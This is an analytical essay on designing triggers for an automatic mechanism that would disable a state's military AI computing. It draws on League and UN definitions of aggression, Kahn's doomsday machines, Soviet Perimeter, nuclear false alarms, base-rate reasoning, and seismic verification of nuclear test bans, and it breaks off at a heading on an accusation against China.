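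If state A expects B to attack within an hour and strikes first, the Geneva Protocol could label B the aggressor. The Protocol allowed A to go to war only to resist aggression or with the League's agreement. A could have reported B's preparations to the Council, but that would help little with an hour left. Refusing arbitration would count against A, but nobody has had time to propose it. If the Council can't agree that A is the aggressor, it orders an armistice. A accepts because it has already destroyed its targets. B wants to hit back and refuses, which makes B the aggressor under the Protocol.

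The London conventions avoid this result because their definition of an aggressor doesn't depend on what A believed. A attacked first, so A is the aggressor, even if B really was about to launch its missiles. B would like this rule because A couldn't escape the penalty by claiming it had feared an attack. A would have to accept that it might suffer the first strike. That may be tolerable if most of A's forces would survive, but if they wouldn't, A would be relying on a promise for its survival.

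Governments have never settled whether a state may strike first to forestall an attack being prepared against it. The United Nations' *Question of defining aggression* (1952), a report by the Secretary-General, records the view that such a state isn't an aggressor, and the opposing view that it is starting a preventive war and that only international bodies may take preventive action. Jean Spiropoulos, a Greek jurist quoted in the report, thought that acting first wasn't enough to make a state an aggressor, because aggression also required an aggressive intention.

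Resolution 3314 did not settle this dispute. Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments and lawyers think this means the attack must have begun, while others would allow A to act against an attack that was truly imminent. If the second group is right, A's strike didn't breach the Charter, so it isn't even prima facie evidence of aggression. Gerald Fitzmaurice, who represented Britain in the UN debates, had complained that general definitions relied on terms such as "self-defence", which themselves needed defining.

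The Kampala rules require prosecutors to prove, among other things, that A's leaders knew the facts that made the attack unlawful, so leaders who were fooled by forged launch signals would have a good defence. This test makes sense in a criminal trial, where judges can spend years on the evidence. An automatic trigger can't use it, because no sensor can detect what A's leaders believed.

The hacking case exposes a different weakness in the London list. A's hackers don't cross a frontier or attack with land, naval or air forces, so the list doesn't cover their intrusion. If B traces the intrusion and bombs the building it came from, B is the first to commit a listed act, and the rule penalizes B.

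The 1974 list includes the use of "any weapons" against another state's territory. A lawyer might stretch this to cover malware that wrecks a radar, but malware that disables it for an hour would be harder to include. The Security Council could fill the gap by calling the intrusion aggression, but it would first need to be convinced that A was responsible, which A would deny.

The oldest text, the Geneva Protocol of 1924, covers this case surprisingly well. It banned any action during a dispute that was likely to make matters worse, which is broad enough to include malware. A two-thirds majority of the Council could order an investigation inside the countries concerned, which had promised to give investigators every facility. If the investigators traced the intrusion to A, the Council had to order A to stop, and could decide on further measures if A refused. This would probably be too slow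 to save B in a war, but it shows that discretion helps in cases the drafters could not have foreseen.

### Lists or judgement

Supporters of lists wanted governments to know in advance which acts would count against them. According to the United Nations report, Politis also hoped a clear rule would make it harder to excuse an aggressor for political reasons. Salvador de Madariaga of Spain liked the automatic method because no government would have to take responsibility for accusing another. The Soviet delegate Valerian Dovgalevsky thought the more automatic the finding, the better for peace.

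The record of the bodies that were supposed to use judgement gives these arguments some support. By 1952, Korea was the only conflict in which the Security Council had ruled on the question of aggression. Even then, it called North Korea's invasion of June 1950 a "breach of the peace" rather than an act of aggression. It could act partly because the Soviet Union, which had a veto, was absent from the votes.

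Fitzmaurice replied that a definition wouldn't deter major aggressors. They would ask whether they were likely to win, and at most change their methods to look better in public. He also thought it might sometimes be wise not to name an aggressor that seemed ready to stop. The Italian delegate, di Soragna, worried that under the 1933 list, burning a single cottage might set off full international action, while a state that massacred another country's nationals for days might face only slow peaceful procedures.

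Mexico's delegate, Castañeda, accepted that a fixed rule would sometimes produce injustice. He thought this was true of any law, and that the purpose of law was to let people foresee the consequences of their actions. This is a good defence of a rule whose mistakes can be corrected afterwards, but it is less convincing if a mistake has already cut the power to a country's military data centres during a crisis.

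Politis gave di Soragna a more practical answer, pointing out that a strict definition of the aggressor didn't have to lead to automatic sanctions. A council could accept that burning the cottage met the definition and still decide to do very little about it. Automatic degradation removes that choice unless the designers add an override or set smaller penalties for smaller violations. A and B could use a list like the one from 1933, but it would have to be much narrower, perhaps covering only large missile attacks. B would then need some other protection against A's hackers, and A would have to give up striking first even when it was sure that B was about to attack.

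## Nuclear warning systems that had to recognise an attack

Even if A and B limited their trigger to large missile attacks, they would still need sensors and computers that could recognise one. The United States and the Soviet Union built such systems to warn of attacks on themselves, and the systems' errors are some of the best evidence of how an automatic trigger might perform.

### Kahn's doomsday machines

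Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined a very simple trigger in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. In the extract that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), a computer is connected to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the country, the computer sets off a device that kills everyone on Earth. Kahn supposed it might cost $10 billion.

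Counting explosions avoids most arguments about who qualifies as an aggressor. The computer doesn't need to identify who sent the bombs or determine why, because the device kills the attacker along with everyone else. Automatic degradation penalizes one state, so its trigger also has to establish that that state was the attacker.

In Kahn's "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine", the United States would publish a "Soviet Criminal Code" listing in great detail what the Soviet Union must not do, and give a computer plenty of information about world affairs. If the computer detected a violation, it would blow up the world. Kahn expected the Soviet Union to build its own machine and race to publish its own code first. He thought the two codes would almost certainly clash, since the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side from building a doomsday machine.

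Kahn described doomsday machines in order to reject them. According to a Hudson Institute summary, he had six requirements for a deterrent: it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, hard to set off by accident, and controllable. A doomsday machine is frightening and inexorable, but if it fails to deter, it "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Kahn thought most leaders would rather run a large risk of surprise attack than buy one. Turning off A's data centres is far less terrible, but A would still have to choose between a mechanism that nobody can stop and one that somebody controls.

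### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built something closer to Kahn's machine than any other known system. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. According to Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, they were part of an exercise of a secret system for retaliating after a nuclear attack had killed the country's leaders. This system is now usually called Perimeter or Dead Hand. Blair, who had interviewed Russians who designed and operated it, described it roughly as follows:

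1. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest military command, activates a radio station near Moscow by sending it part of the code that unlocks the missiles.
2. Equipment at the station watches for nuclear explosions nearby and for a break in communications with the General Staff.
3. If it detects both, the station sends a launch order to special rockets hidden among the ordinary missiles.
4. These rockets take off and spend about half an hour broadcasting the order to missiles across the country.

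According to a 2009 Wired account quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, Perimeter's sensors measured ground tremors, radiation and air pressure. An earthquake might produce a tremor and a damaged cable might cut off the General Staff, but Perimeter would act only if someone had already switched it on and it detected several such signs together.

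Accounts differ on what the crew could do. Blair thought that a small team carried out certain mechanical procedures and that everything else was "totally automated". RAND calls Dead Hand an automated system that could launch without real-time orders from national leaders. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, which draws on an account by one of Perimeter's builders, reports that it was not completely automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz write that the loss of contact transferred launch authority to a junior official in a protected bunker, which would leave the last decision to a person.

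Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thinks people have confused Perimeter with a fully automatic retaliation system that the Soviet Union never built. His *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) quotes a 1985 Communist Party document in which Oleg Belyakov, a senior official responsible for the arms industry, complained that a proposal for such a system had received too little attention. Belyakov would hardly have written this if Perimeter were already fully automatic. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), Podvig accepts that a reserve command post could order a launch after detecting explosions and losing contact with the leadership. How much freedom its crew had is unknown, but he concludes that somebody would still have had to assess the situation.

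Podvig has the stronger case on full automation because he relies on a document from the time. But a crew that could refuse in theory might not have refused after seeing evidence of nuclear explosions and hearing nothing from Moscow.

Belyakov wanted the Soviet Union to tell its adversary when it switched on the automatic system. Telling the adversary matters even more with automatic degradation, since a rival can't be reassured by a switch it doesn't know about. But telling a rival may not be enough. When the Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, the United States was very sceptical. Yet Podvig says that Soviet forces had neither the ability nor a plan to carry out a first strike against American strategic forces.

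Perimeter also differs from automatic degradation because a Soviet leader who feared an American attack had a strong reason to activate it in a crisis, whereas a president of A who was planning a surprise attack would leave the degradation mechanism off. The mechanism would therefore have to stay on all the time, which would expose A to false alarms in quiet years as well as in crises.

### False alarms

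On 9 November 1979, screens at American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president was to direct a nuclear war, without the president on board. Data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found that none had detected a launch, and dismissed the alarm after about six minutes.

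A penalty triggered by what the screens showed would have taken effect, but one triggered by readings straight from the sensors would not have, because the sensors were working properly.

A Soviet commander had made a similar mistake in January 1978. Podvig reports that the commander was showing a radar station in the Far East to a visiting party official and ran the main computer in training mode without telling his superiors. A simulated Chinese attack appeared at every higher command centre. The early-warning army's headquarters called off the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

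A faulty computer chip caused the American alarm of 3 June 1980. The equipment that linked the warning centre to other command posts constantly sent messages giving the number of missiles detected, normally zero. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, so screens showed first a couple of missiles and then hundreds. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers changed erratically and differed from one command post to another, and the sensors had detected nothing. Officers decided within minutes that there was no attack. Engineers traced the fault only after a second false alarm three days later.

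Those messages would probably have satisfied a fixed rule at the receiving end. The designers could have prevented this by requiring every command post to receive the same number, if they had anticipated that kind of fault.

The error behind the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 began with the sensors' data. A computer processing signals from early-warning satellites reported one American missile launch and, a few minutes later, several more. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had misled the system, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*. The crew tested the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. But Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, could also see the satellites' pictures, which didn't confirm a launch. He reported a false alarm within minutes. He later said he became certain only after more than twenty minutes, when nothing had landed.

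Petrov also relied on facts that weren't in the satellite data. He thought an attack without warning was unlikely, that the United States wouldn't begin a nuclear war with a handful of missiles, and that a satellite system accepted for service only nine months earlier might well be wrong. The alarm would have met a rule based on the computer's "missile attack" signal, but not the invented rule in the first section of this report, which requires more than ten launches and two separate sensor networks.

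Analysts disagree about whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks war could easily have followed if he had trusted the machine. Podvig considers that extremely unlikely. The alarm seems to have gone automatically to the General Staff before Petrov's assessment did, and other officers would probably have recognized it as false too. At most, they could have issued a preliminary command, which made it technically possible to transmit a launch order but didn't launch anything. Podvig's explanation of the procedure is convincing, though he warns that the Soviet record is incomplete. If he is right, avoiding war depended on caution throughout the chain of command, and an automatic penalty would have removed that chain.

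On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a rocket that Norway had launched towards the North Pole to study the upper atmosphere, and the warning system apparently raised an alarm. The rocket was much larger than earlier ones from the same site. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably didn't reach the radar's operators. By most accounts, they had to track the rocket for several minutes to see that it wasn't heading for Russia.

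President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", a terminal for authorizing nuclear launches, during the incident. Podvig doubts this because there is some evidence that officers only demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the day after the launch.

The rocket wouldn't have met a rule that required ten missiles, but it might have met one that required only a single missile. B could still have reason to want the single-missile rule, because an attacker might begin by exploding one nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to disrupt radars and communications, and B wouldn't want to wait for nine more.

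### Waiting for better evidence

These systems were built to detect attacks on their owners, but a degradation mechanism has to detect attacks by its owner. State B's warning system is the obvious source of evidence that state A has attacked. In September 1983, however, Soviet satellites falsely reported an American missile attack because of sunlight reflecting off clouds. If the United States had agreed to disable its military computers whenever those satellites reported an American attack, this false alarm would have disabled them.

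A rule triggered only by nuclear explosions would have avoided all of these false alarms. The Soviet command normally expected to wait for explosions before ordering retaliation, which it could do because enough of its missiles would survive. Podvig cites an estimate in a Soviet document that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

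B could accept the same delay if its own forces were likely to survive. But the penalty would then begin only after A had hit B, and a cyberattack or a conventional first strike would never trigger a rule that required nuclear explosions.

The designers could instead keep a fast trigger and delay the penalty by an hour. An hour would have been long enough to expose each of these false alarms, but a delay is useful only if somebody can cancel the penalty, so A and B would again be arguing about the override. A could also use its military AI freely during that hour, when it would probably help most.

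People were good at spotting false alarms partly because they didn't trust their equipment. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on alert. Podvig reports that only one obeyed, while the others recognized the mistake. Automatic switches would have carried out the order at every centre. But crews who are used to false alarms may also dismiss a real one.

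### How often an alarm is real

Suppose that the chance of an attack in any year is 1 in 1,000. A warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and has a 1 per cent chance each year of giving a false alarm. In 100,000 such years there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. The other 99,900 years would produce 999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

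99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9 per cent.

The share is so low because attacks are much rarer than the system's mistakes.

An alarm is much more likely to be real in a crisis. If the chance of an attack rises to 1 in 10 and the system works as before, about 92 per cent of alarms are real. Petrov reasoned similarly when he considered how likely a surprise attack was. A fixed rule could also account for the level of tension, but someone would have to measure it. The Soviet Union tried to estimate the risk of an American first strike with a computer program, VRYAN. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, its operators fed it selected data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggression, and its results contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983.

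Requiring two independent sensors to agree greatly reduces false alarms. If each has the error rates above, the chance that both give a false alarm in the same year is 1 in 10,000, and the chance that they do so at the same moment is much lower. Even at 1 in 10,000, about 91 per cent of joint alarms would be real. The chance of missing an attack rises from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, which seems a worthwhile trade-off.

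The sensors have to be independent all the way to the switch, though. In 1979 a simulated attack appeared on the screens that were supposed to combine reports from the United States' satellites and radars, so the number of sensors made no difference. If one in ten of each sensor's false alarms comes from a fault that affects both sensors, such as one in a shared computer, only about 48 per cent of joint alarms are real.

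Requiring two sensors to report an attack also gives A another way to hide one, because A can escape the penalty by blinding either sensor. However, B would have to deceive both to fake an attack. Waiting for both reports also takes time, because satellites can detect a missile's exhaust soon after launch, but a ground radar can't detect the missile until it rises above the radar's horizon.

A and B would also have trouble agreeing on the figures for these calculations. They could estimate the rate of accidental false alarms by running the system for several years without a penalty attached. They couldn't test it on real first strikes, so the detection rate, which matters most to B, would remain a guess. AI may find patterns that older software misses, but Horowitz points out that its developers would have to train it on simulated nuclear attacks, and that an adversary might learn to deceive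 it. If governments trusted such a system completely, they might remove the officers who could catch its mistakes.

### Are automatic threats more believable?

Kahn's machine was supposed to deter because nobody could lose their nerve and stop it. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in the survey experiments mentioned earlier, about a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Participants first read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin to NATO not to use strike aircraft or missiles there, then a version in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO was doing so. In one form of the threat, Putin kept the final decision, while in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft.

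In the two public studies, each person saw only one of the nuclear threats. The second study left out a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, because the wording might have exaggerated the difference. The members of parliament saw both threats in random order.

| Participants | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Willingness to back down | Fear of accidental use |
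|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 12 points higher with automation | 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, against 10.9% without automation | Over 13 points higher with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No significant difference | Higher with automation |
| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | 39.1%, against 38.5% without automation; not significant | Support for crossing the line about 9 points lower with automation | 28.2%, against 26.3% without automation; not significant |

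The politicians' answers matter most because politicians are closest to the people who would make such decisions. They were more willing to give in to an automated threat even though they didn't find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters. Neither explanation gives much reason to think automation would make a promise more reassuring. Not knowing whether a machine will fire may frighten a country into backing down, but B feels less safe if it is unsure whether A's switch will work.

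The main objection to automating a threat is that automation makes an accident harder to stop for the same reason that it makes the threat believable. A state that threatens others may gain from this, because fear of an accident gives its opponent another reason to back down, but a state that binds itself gains much less. If its switch goes off by mistake, it loses its own data centres, and its rival may be tempted to take advantage.

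The experiments also left out the problem of verification, because participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automated system was switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, think real governments would find this extremely hard to verify, because a state wouldn't share the system's code for fear that an enemy would find a weakness in it. They add that states might bluff about having such a system to gain its benefits without the danger. A would be tempted to bluff about a degradation mechanism too, because if B believed in a fake one, A would be protected from preventive war and still free to attack.

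## Seismic evidence of secret nuclear tests

An underground nuclear explosion sends tremors into other countries, where a rival can record them without anyone's permission. Rival states have still disagreed about what such tremors prove, although this access should make secret tests one of the easier violations to agree on. The United States and the Soviet Union argued about the evidence for decades, and in 2026 the United States and China disputed a tremor from June 2020.

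### From tremor to explosion

Wind, traffic and ocean waves keep the ground moving all the time, so a monitoring station first has to detect a change in this movement. The usual detector divides the average movement over a short period by the average over a longer one, and reports a signal if the ratio exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches weaker explosions but also more passing lorries. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, describes this method as robust but notes that it ignores the shape of the signal. Combining recordings from several instruments helps because random noise partly cancels out. In theory, 16 instruments can detect a signal four times weaker than one can.

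Analysts then have to work out which signals at different stations came from the same source. They rely mainly on P-waves, the fastest seismic waves, which travel through the Earth much as sound travels through air. The arrival times at several stations show where the waves started.

Analysts can attribute a seismic signal to the wrong event. In September 1957 the United States carried out Rainier, the first underground nuclear test to contain all its radioactive debris. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, equivalent to 1,700 tonnes of TNT. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that stations had detected the test no more than 400 km away, then raised the figure to 3,700 km because of a recording from Alaska. But *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) points out that the Alaskan station recorded many signals of about that size within the same 24 hours.

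Finally, analysts decide what the event was. If it began deeper than anyone can drill, it was an earthquake. For shallower events, they compare the strength of different kinds of seismic wave. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction and produces strong P-waves. In an earthquake, rock slides along a fault, which usually produces stronger shear waves and surface waves. Richards and Zavales cite an American test in the Aleutian Islands that had a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9. An earthquake with equally strong P-waves would have measured about 6.1. Each unit of magnitude means ten times as much ground movement, so the explosion's surface waves were about 160 times weaker.

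Seismic evidence can be very clear at a well-studied site. Kitov and Rozhkov (2017), in *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks*, compared the waves from North Korea's six nuclear tests with those from six aftershocks and found almost no chance of confusing the two. They warn that this may not hold for ordinary earthquakes in the same area.

Small explosions are much harder to identify. Their shear and surface waves may be too weak to stand out from the noise, which leaves only a faint P-wave at one or two stations. There are also far more small earthquakes to rule out. About 7,500 a year reach magnitude 4, and roughly ten times as many reach magnitude 3.

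A state can also weaken the seismic signal of a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, so that the blast doesn't crush the surrounding rock. Seismologists call this decoupling. Kitov estimates that a cavity about 20 metres in radius could hide a one-kiloton explosion, though radioactive gas might escape through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test. Setting off the bomb in loose gravel and sand also weakens the signal, to about a seventh of its strength in tuff, a soft volcanic rock, but the ground above would probably collapse and leave a visible crater.

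Comparing new recordings with the waveform of an earlier event at the same place can lower the detection limit about tenfold, which also gives analysts more faint events to explain. *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (2021) examines whether weak tremors near North Korea's test site could have been tiny secret tests or chemical blasts. It finds that every tremor its method could detect could also have been an aftershock.

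### The network that nobody built

In July 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva at the Conference of Experts to work out whether governments could police a ban on nuclear tests. They had data from only one underground test, Rainier. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of one-kiloton explosions would take about 650 posts. The experts settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, they expected this network to identify at least 90 per cent of tremors equivalent to five kilotons or more, and to locate them within about five miles.

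That left up to a tenth of these tremors unexplained, which meant 20 a year by the Soviet estimate and 100 by the American one. Western governments wanted every suspicious unexplained tremor to lead to an inspection. The Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member. The experts couldn't settle this disagreement, and A and B would have the same one over an override.

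The experts also disagreed about who should run the posts. The only accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake was to check which way the ground first moved. An explosion should push it up at every station, while an earthquake should pull it down at some. Western experts pointed out that a Soviet crew could make a Soviet test look like an earthquake by switching a few wires to reverse the recording. The method later proved unreliable even with honest crews, because noise often hides the first movement.

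The United States carried out more underground tests in October 1958, in the Hardtack II series. The following January, its negotiators told the Soviet side that the agreed network could identify 90 per cent of explosions only above about 20 kilotons, not five. American seismologists had cut their estimate of Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. Weaker earthquakes are more common, so the lower estimate meant that many more earthquakes would look like an explosion of a given yield. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that the Soviet Union and China together had 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that the network couldn't distinguish from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, according to Richards and Zavales, seismologists knew that the true number was about zero.

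James Fisk, who had led the American delegation in 1958, thought the new data considerably more reliable than Rainier's, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. The Soviet side at first refused to discuss the data because the instruments weren't the agreed type. It later objected, with better reason, that fewer than thirty of the stations were calibrated well enough to measure magnitude, and that the American averages included stations 1,000 to 2,000 km from the tests, where the structure of the Earth weakens the waves.

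Both sides had a point, since one small test was far too little evidence for the 1958 agreement, but only two of the eight underground explosions in Hardtack II produced data good enough to replace that evidence. The United States had collected the new data itself and was also the country asking for a stricter system, which probably made the dispute harder to settle.

Decoupling, which means muffling a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, made the suspicion worse. Albert Latter of RAND calculated in 1959 that a large enough cavity could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, though an American panel thought ten was more realistic. When Latter and the physicist Hans Bethe presented the theory in Geneva, Bethe thought the Soviet scientists seemed stunned that Americans believed them capable of cheating on such a scale. The Soviet side asked why a country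 that wanted an agreement would work so hard on ways to evade it. But a monitoring system is hard to trust unless somebody has tried to defeat it, and the designers of an automatic penalty would face the same accusation if they tested its sensors by trying to fool them.

### Magnitude 4.75 and the inspection quotas

In February 1960 the United States offered to ban only those underground tests that monitors could hope to identify, and proposed a limit of seismic magnitude 4.75. Its experts thought this corresponded to an explosion of about 19 or 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted the limit in March, on condition that both sides also temporarily stopped smaller tests.

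When the two governments agreed on a limit of magnitude 4.75, neither knew what explosive yield it corresponded to. It later turned out to mean about 10 kilotons for a typical test in Nevada but only 2.5 at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so the limit would have been about four times stricter for the Soviet Union. A warning had come in March 1960, when Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kyrgyzstan and reported a signal as strong as a five-kiloton explosion would have produced in Rainier-type rock. Latter refused to accept the report because it lacked confirming details.

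Inspections were a bigger obstacle than the limit. The United States wanted to inspect about 30 per cent of unexplained events, which it expected would require about twenty visits a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government thought inspectors would spy, and said the number was a political matter. In 1961 it offered three. After the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy reduced the American demand to between eight and ten, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three. By most accounts, the Americans later went as low as seven. In private talks in January 1963, the two sides also disagreed about how many automatic seismic stations to put on Soviet territory. The Americans wanted at least seven, and the Soviets accepted three.

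A simple calculation suggests that the dispute over the number of inspections mattered less than both sides thought. By 1962 the United States expected only 10 to 15 unexplained events a year above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union. Suppose there are twelve, plus one secret test, and inspectors choose among the thirteen at random. Three inspections have a 23 per cent chance of including the test, and nine have a 69 per cent chance. But a single test is unlikely to be worth breaking a treaty for. If the Soviet Union carries out four, three inspections have about a 61 per cent chance of including at least one. Inspectors would improve these odds by going to the most suspicious places first, though they might visit the right place and find nothing.

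Fixed technical rules were no easier to agree on than quotas. In 1960 the Soviet side proposed that monitors could request an inspection only if they had located an event within an area of 200 square kilometres and it had begun no more than 60 km down. In December 1961 the United States set off Gnome, a three-kiloton nuclear device, about 350 metres underground in New Mexico. Seismologists initially estimated its depth at 130 km, and the explosion lay outside the area that inspectors would have been allowed to search. The proposed rule would therefore have classified it as an earthquake.

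Kennedy doubted that he could get a treaty through the Senate with so few inspections. In July 1963 negotiators in Moscow made a last attempt at a complete ban, gave up within days, and agreed instead to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The resulting Limited Test Ban Treaty allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris left the testing country, and had no provisions for verification. Governments carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

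Disagreement over seismic evidence was only one reason for this. The heads of the American armed forces supported the 1963 treaty only on conditions that included an extensive programme of underground tests, so some powerful people did not want better evidence to make a complete ban possible. Still, Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s seismologists could do what the United States had asked for in 1963, largely because they had learned to compare P-waves with surface waves. Richards and Zavales also think the network proposed in 1958 would have worked about ten times better than required.

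### The 150-kiloton limit and the wrong rock

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Bomb designers can't predict a yield exactly, so they accepted that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year wouldn't count as violations. The two governments also promised to exchange the yields of some past tests and details of the local geology, which would help each side interpret the other's seismic signals. But the treaty was still stalled in the Senate in the 1980s amid arguments over Soviet cheating, as Michael Krepon recalls in *The return of nuclear testing?* on Arms Control Wonk. Because the exchange was to begin only after ratification, those arguments continued without the data that might have settled them.

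Seismometers measure magnitude, which analysts have to convert into yield. Richards and Zavales give formulas published in 1981 for Nevada and in 1992 for the main Soviet site, where m is magnitude and Y is yield in kilotons:

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

For a Soviet test of magnitude 6.0, the Nevada formula gives log Y = (6.0 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.57, or about 370 kilotons. The Kazakhstan formula gives log Y = (6.0 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.07, or about 117 kilotons. An analyst who used the Nevada formula would therefore report a test more than twice the treaty limit, when it was actually within the limit.

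The difference arises because the rock deep beneath Nevada is hotter and absorbs more of the waves' energy. American agencies had made some allowance for this, so their actual estimates were less inaccurate than the one in the example, but they disagreed about how large the allowance should be.

In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely" violation of the 150-kiloton limit, though it admitted the evidence was ambiguous. It repeated the charge in later reports. Lynn Sykes of Columbia University and other seismologists replied that the tests were within the limit once analysts properly accounted for the effect of deep rock on seismic waves. Surface waves, which deep rock affects less, also gave lower yield estimates. The CIA reduced its estimates in 1986. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, found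 the pattern of Soviet tests consistent with the limit.

More stations wouldn't have removed this kind of error, because every station outside the Soviet Union recorded waves that started in the same Soviet rock. The sensors worked, and the two governments accepted the limit but disagreed about how to convert seismic readings into explosive yield.

Random errors would remain even with the right formula. If a state tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about half of all unbiased estimates will be above 150. Suppose, therefore, that a penalty applies only when the estimate exceeds 225 kilotons, and that 95 per cent of estimates are within a factor of 1.5 of the true yield. A legal 150-kiloton test then has a 2.5 per cent chance of triggering the penalty, and over twenty such tests the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 per cent. A state that tests at 200 kilotons will escape the penalty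 about seven times in ten. The agreement to excuse occasional slight breaches was a sensible way to handle these errors, but it relied on governments to decide which breaches were slight.

In August 1988 a Soviet team measured an American nuclear test in Nevada at close range, and in September an American team did the same at a Soviet test in Kazakhstan. Each team lowered an electrical cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and the team calculated the yield from the wave's speed. Seismic estimates that allowed for the Kazakh rock were close to the direct measurement, which supported the scientists who had defended the Soviet record.

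A new protocol in June 1990 let each side measure tests planned above 50 kilotons in this way, send inspectors to those planned above 35 kilotons, and use seismic stations on the other's territory. The treaty entered into force that December, sixteen years after the two governments signed it. The Soviet Union had conducted its last test seven weeks earlier. Joint measurements made agreement easier, but the Cold War was also ending, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

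### The 1996 treaty: shared data and no official verdict

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions but leaves each government to decide whether one has occurred. An international network sends its recordings to a data centre in Vienna, which shares them with member states and publishes lists of events. The centre can filter out events that look natural, but it doesn't declare that an event was a nuclear test.

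Every government has the same recordings, which makes it harder for any of them to dismiss the recordings as a rival's invention. The centre doesn't rule on what the recordings show, so it doesn't have to accuse a powerful member. But two governments can reach opposite conclusions from the same recording, and nobody has the authority to say which is right.

Once the treaty is in force, a member can request an inspection, using data from the network, its own national technical means or both. At least 30 of the 51 members of an Executive Council have to vote in favour. This threshold was a compromise between the United States, which had wanted inspections to go ahead unless the Council voted to stop them, and China, which had wanted them to require a two-thirds majority. Because the treaty counts only votes in favour, a member that abstains in effect helps the accused. The League of Nations'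 1924 rule worked the other way, since a presumed aggressor needed a unanimous vote to be cleared.

Requiring 30 of the Council's 51 votes might be a reasonable safeguard against false alarms if the decision were about a penalty, but it seems a lot to require for an inspection, whose purpose is to find out what happened. The Council would have to decide within four days of the request, partly because some evidence, such as small aftershocks and short-lived radioactive gases, soon fades.

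None of this is available yet, because the treaty isn't in force. By July 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to the CTBTO, the organization that runs the network. But the treaty can't take effect until 44 particular states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying, while India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed. Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023 (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026).

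The CTBTO's monitoring network is operating, with 307 of its planned 337 facilities certified. It can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more (about 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield). In *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2026), the CTBTO's head says that the network records extremely small events but can't establish the origin of all of them. The treaty's negotiators expected this, so they added consultations, confidence-building measures and inspections.

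The treaty's ban therefore goes well below what the network can reliably identify. Its negotiators understood it to cover any self-sustaining supercritical chain reaction, however small. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2012 US National Academies finding that tests between 100 tonnes and one kiloton could still help to improve weapon designs, while smaller ones could help with safety. The 1960 proposal avoided this gap by banning only what monitors could hope to identify, but it would have permitted much larger tests.

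### The accusation against China

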